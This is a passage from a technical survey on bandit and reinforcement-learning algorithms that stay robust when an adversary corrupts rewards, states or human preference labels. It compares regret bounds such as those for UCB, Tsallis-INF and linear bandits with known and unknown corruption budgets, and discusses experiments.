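In the earlier two-arm example with a million rounds, an attacker needed about 420 interventions to make UCB choose a target arm with a mean of 0.5 most of the time. If the better arm's mean is 0.9, the learner loses about 400,000 in reward. Tsallis-INF loses at most about 1,660 in expectation against an attacker with the same budget who must commit to each intervention before the learner chooses. This bound includes all constants.

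Tsallis-INF chooses arms at random, but this protects it only while the attacker can't see each choice before corrupting the reward. Otherwise, it is about as easy to ruin as UCB. If the attacker uses the simplest of the earlier attacks and sets every reward from the better arm to 0, the learner's guarantee for clean data implies that it picks that arm at most about 400 times on average.

The same argument works in general. Wang and colleagues show that if a learner has regret R on clean data, an attacker who sees its choices can make it fail with a budget of order R. A learner that doesn't know C therefore cannot both have regret of order log T on clean data and withstand every such attack with a budget of order log T. To tolerate larger budgets, it has to learn more slowly on clean data. The table gives the best guarantees discussed here, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

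| Attacker | C known | C unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Commits before the choice | Σ 1/Δᵢ + C | Σ 1/Δᵢ + C |
| Sees the choice first | Σ 1/Δᵢ + KC | √(KT) + KC² |

The last entry is for an algorithm that works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. It starts with wide intervals that allow for a large budget and later narrows them. For a fixed number of arms, its guarantee fails once C reaches about √T.

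### Linear and contextual bandits

In a linear bandit, a false reward does the most damage when the chosen features x point in a direction on which the learner has little data. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore give such observations less weight. The learner measures its uncertainty about x by

u = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x),

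where the matrix Σ adds up the weighted features seen so far. It then gives the observation the weight min(1, α/u) in its regression.

With α = 0.01, an observation with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.02, while one with an uncertainty below 0.01 gets full weight. Changing a reward by c then shifts the estimate by at most α|c|, measured relative to the amount of data in each direction, so the whole attack shifts it by at most αC. With d features, choosing α of order √d/C keeps this shift no larger than the ordinary error from noise.

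If the learner knows C, the regret is of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors, even against an attacker who sees each choice. Earlier algorithms of this kind had dC√T as the second term. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, the new sum is 20,000, while dC√T alone is 10 million, more than the number of rounds. If C is unknown, He and colleagues run the algorithm with an assumed budget of √T. Its regret stays of order d√T if the true C is at most √T, but it has no guarantee for larger C. They prove that no algorithm that performs as well without corruption can tolerate a budget of higher order than √T.

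*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) listed as open a harder case in which the true rewards don't follow a fixed distribution either. Algorithms for such rewards, such as Tsallis-INF, divide the observed reward by the probability of the chosen arm. If an attacker waits until the learner picks an arm that had a probability of 0.01, one unit of corruption changes the estimate by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, October 2026) settled the question. For K actions and a known C, its algorithm has regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, where the best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC.

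Guarantees for more general models are weaker. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers contextual bandits whose rewards come from any finite class of functions, but its regret bound grows with √(TC). For T = 1,000,000 rounds and C = 1,000 corrupted rounds, that term is more than 30,000, before the bound's other factors. In its setting, the attacker must also choose the corrupted rounds before the run starts.

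### Reinforcement learning

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapted BARBAR's epochs to reinforcement learning, with a separate algorithm for attackers who see the learner's action before they act. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) summarises more recent work that achieves regret of order √T + C when an attacker changes where actions lead, even if the rewards are adversarial.

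Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimates immediately after each reward. The learner in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) instead combines many rewards into a robust estimate and uses an adaptive threshold to limit extreme values. Its corruption model follows Huber's work in robust statistics, where a fixed fraction of the data may be false. Total corruption can therefore grow in proportion to time, so some error may remain however long the learner trains.

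*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) gives the first guarantee for Q-learning when an attacker can change both the reward and the observed next state. Its learner updates its table once per batch of steps.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the corruption budget to human preference labels. The attacker sees each honest label and may flip up to C of them, and the learner knows an upper limit on C. The learner gets only one label for each recorded attempt, so it cannot correct a flipped label by asking again and taking the majority.

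### Tests of robust learners

The proofs cover every attack within the budget, including optimised ones, so experiments are mainly useful for showing whether the guarantees matter at realistic sizes. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested a robust version of Thompson sampling with five arms, 500 rounds and a total corruption of about 120. The robust version did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling when its budget was set to 120, as its designers recommend, and when it was set to about 12.7, their recommendation for an unknown budget. It did better only with a budget of 0.5, which the experimenters had tuned for this test.

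The likely reason is that 120 is too much corruption for 500 rounds. With 100 pulls per arm, the allowance C/N is 120/100 = 1.2, which exceeds the full 0-to-1 range of a reward, so the learner can hardly rule out any arm. A budget of 0.5 is smaller than the attack's total corruption, so the learner's guarantee no longer applies, even though the result improves.

*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tested a corruption-robust learner that must also stay within limits on resources such as money. The test ran for 80,000 rounds with a corruption level of 4,000, which was not given to the learner. Corruption raised the robust learner's loss by 1.3 percentage points and an ordinary learner's by 2.6. But the robust learner lost more on clean data, so the test does not show that it was better overall.

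Zimmert and Seldin found a clearer advantage for Tsallis-INF on a sequence designed to mislead standard algorithms. The rewards of all arms rose and fell together while the gaps between them stayed fixed. The regret of UCB and Thompson sampling grew almost linearly with time, while that of Tsallis-INF grew only logarithmically. The sequence was not an attack optimised against Tsallis-INF, and because the gaps never changed, it used none of the corruption budget.
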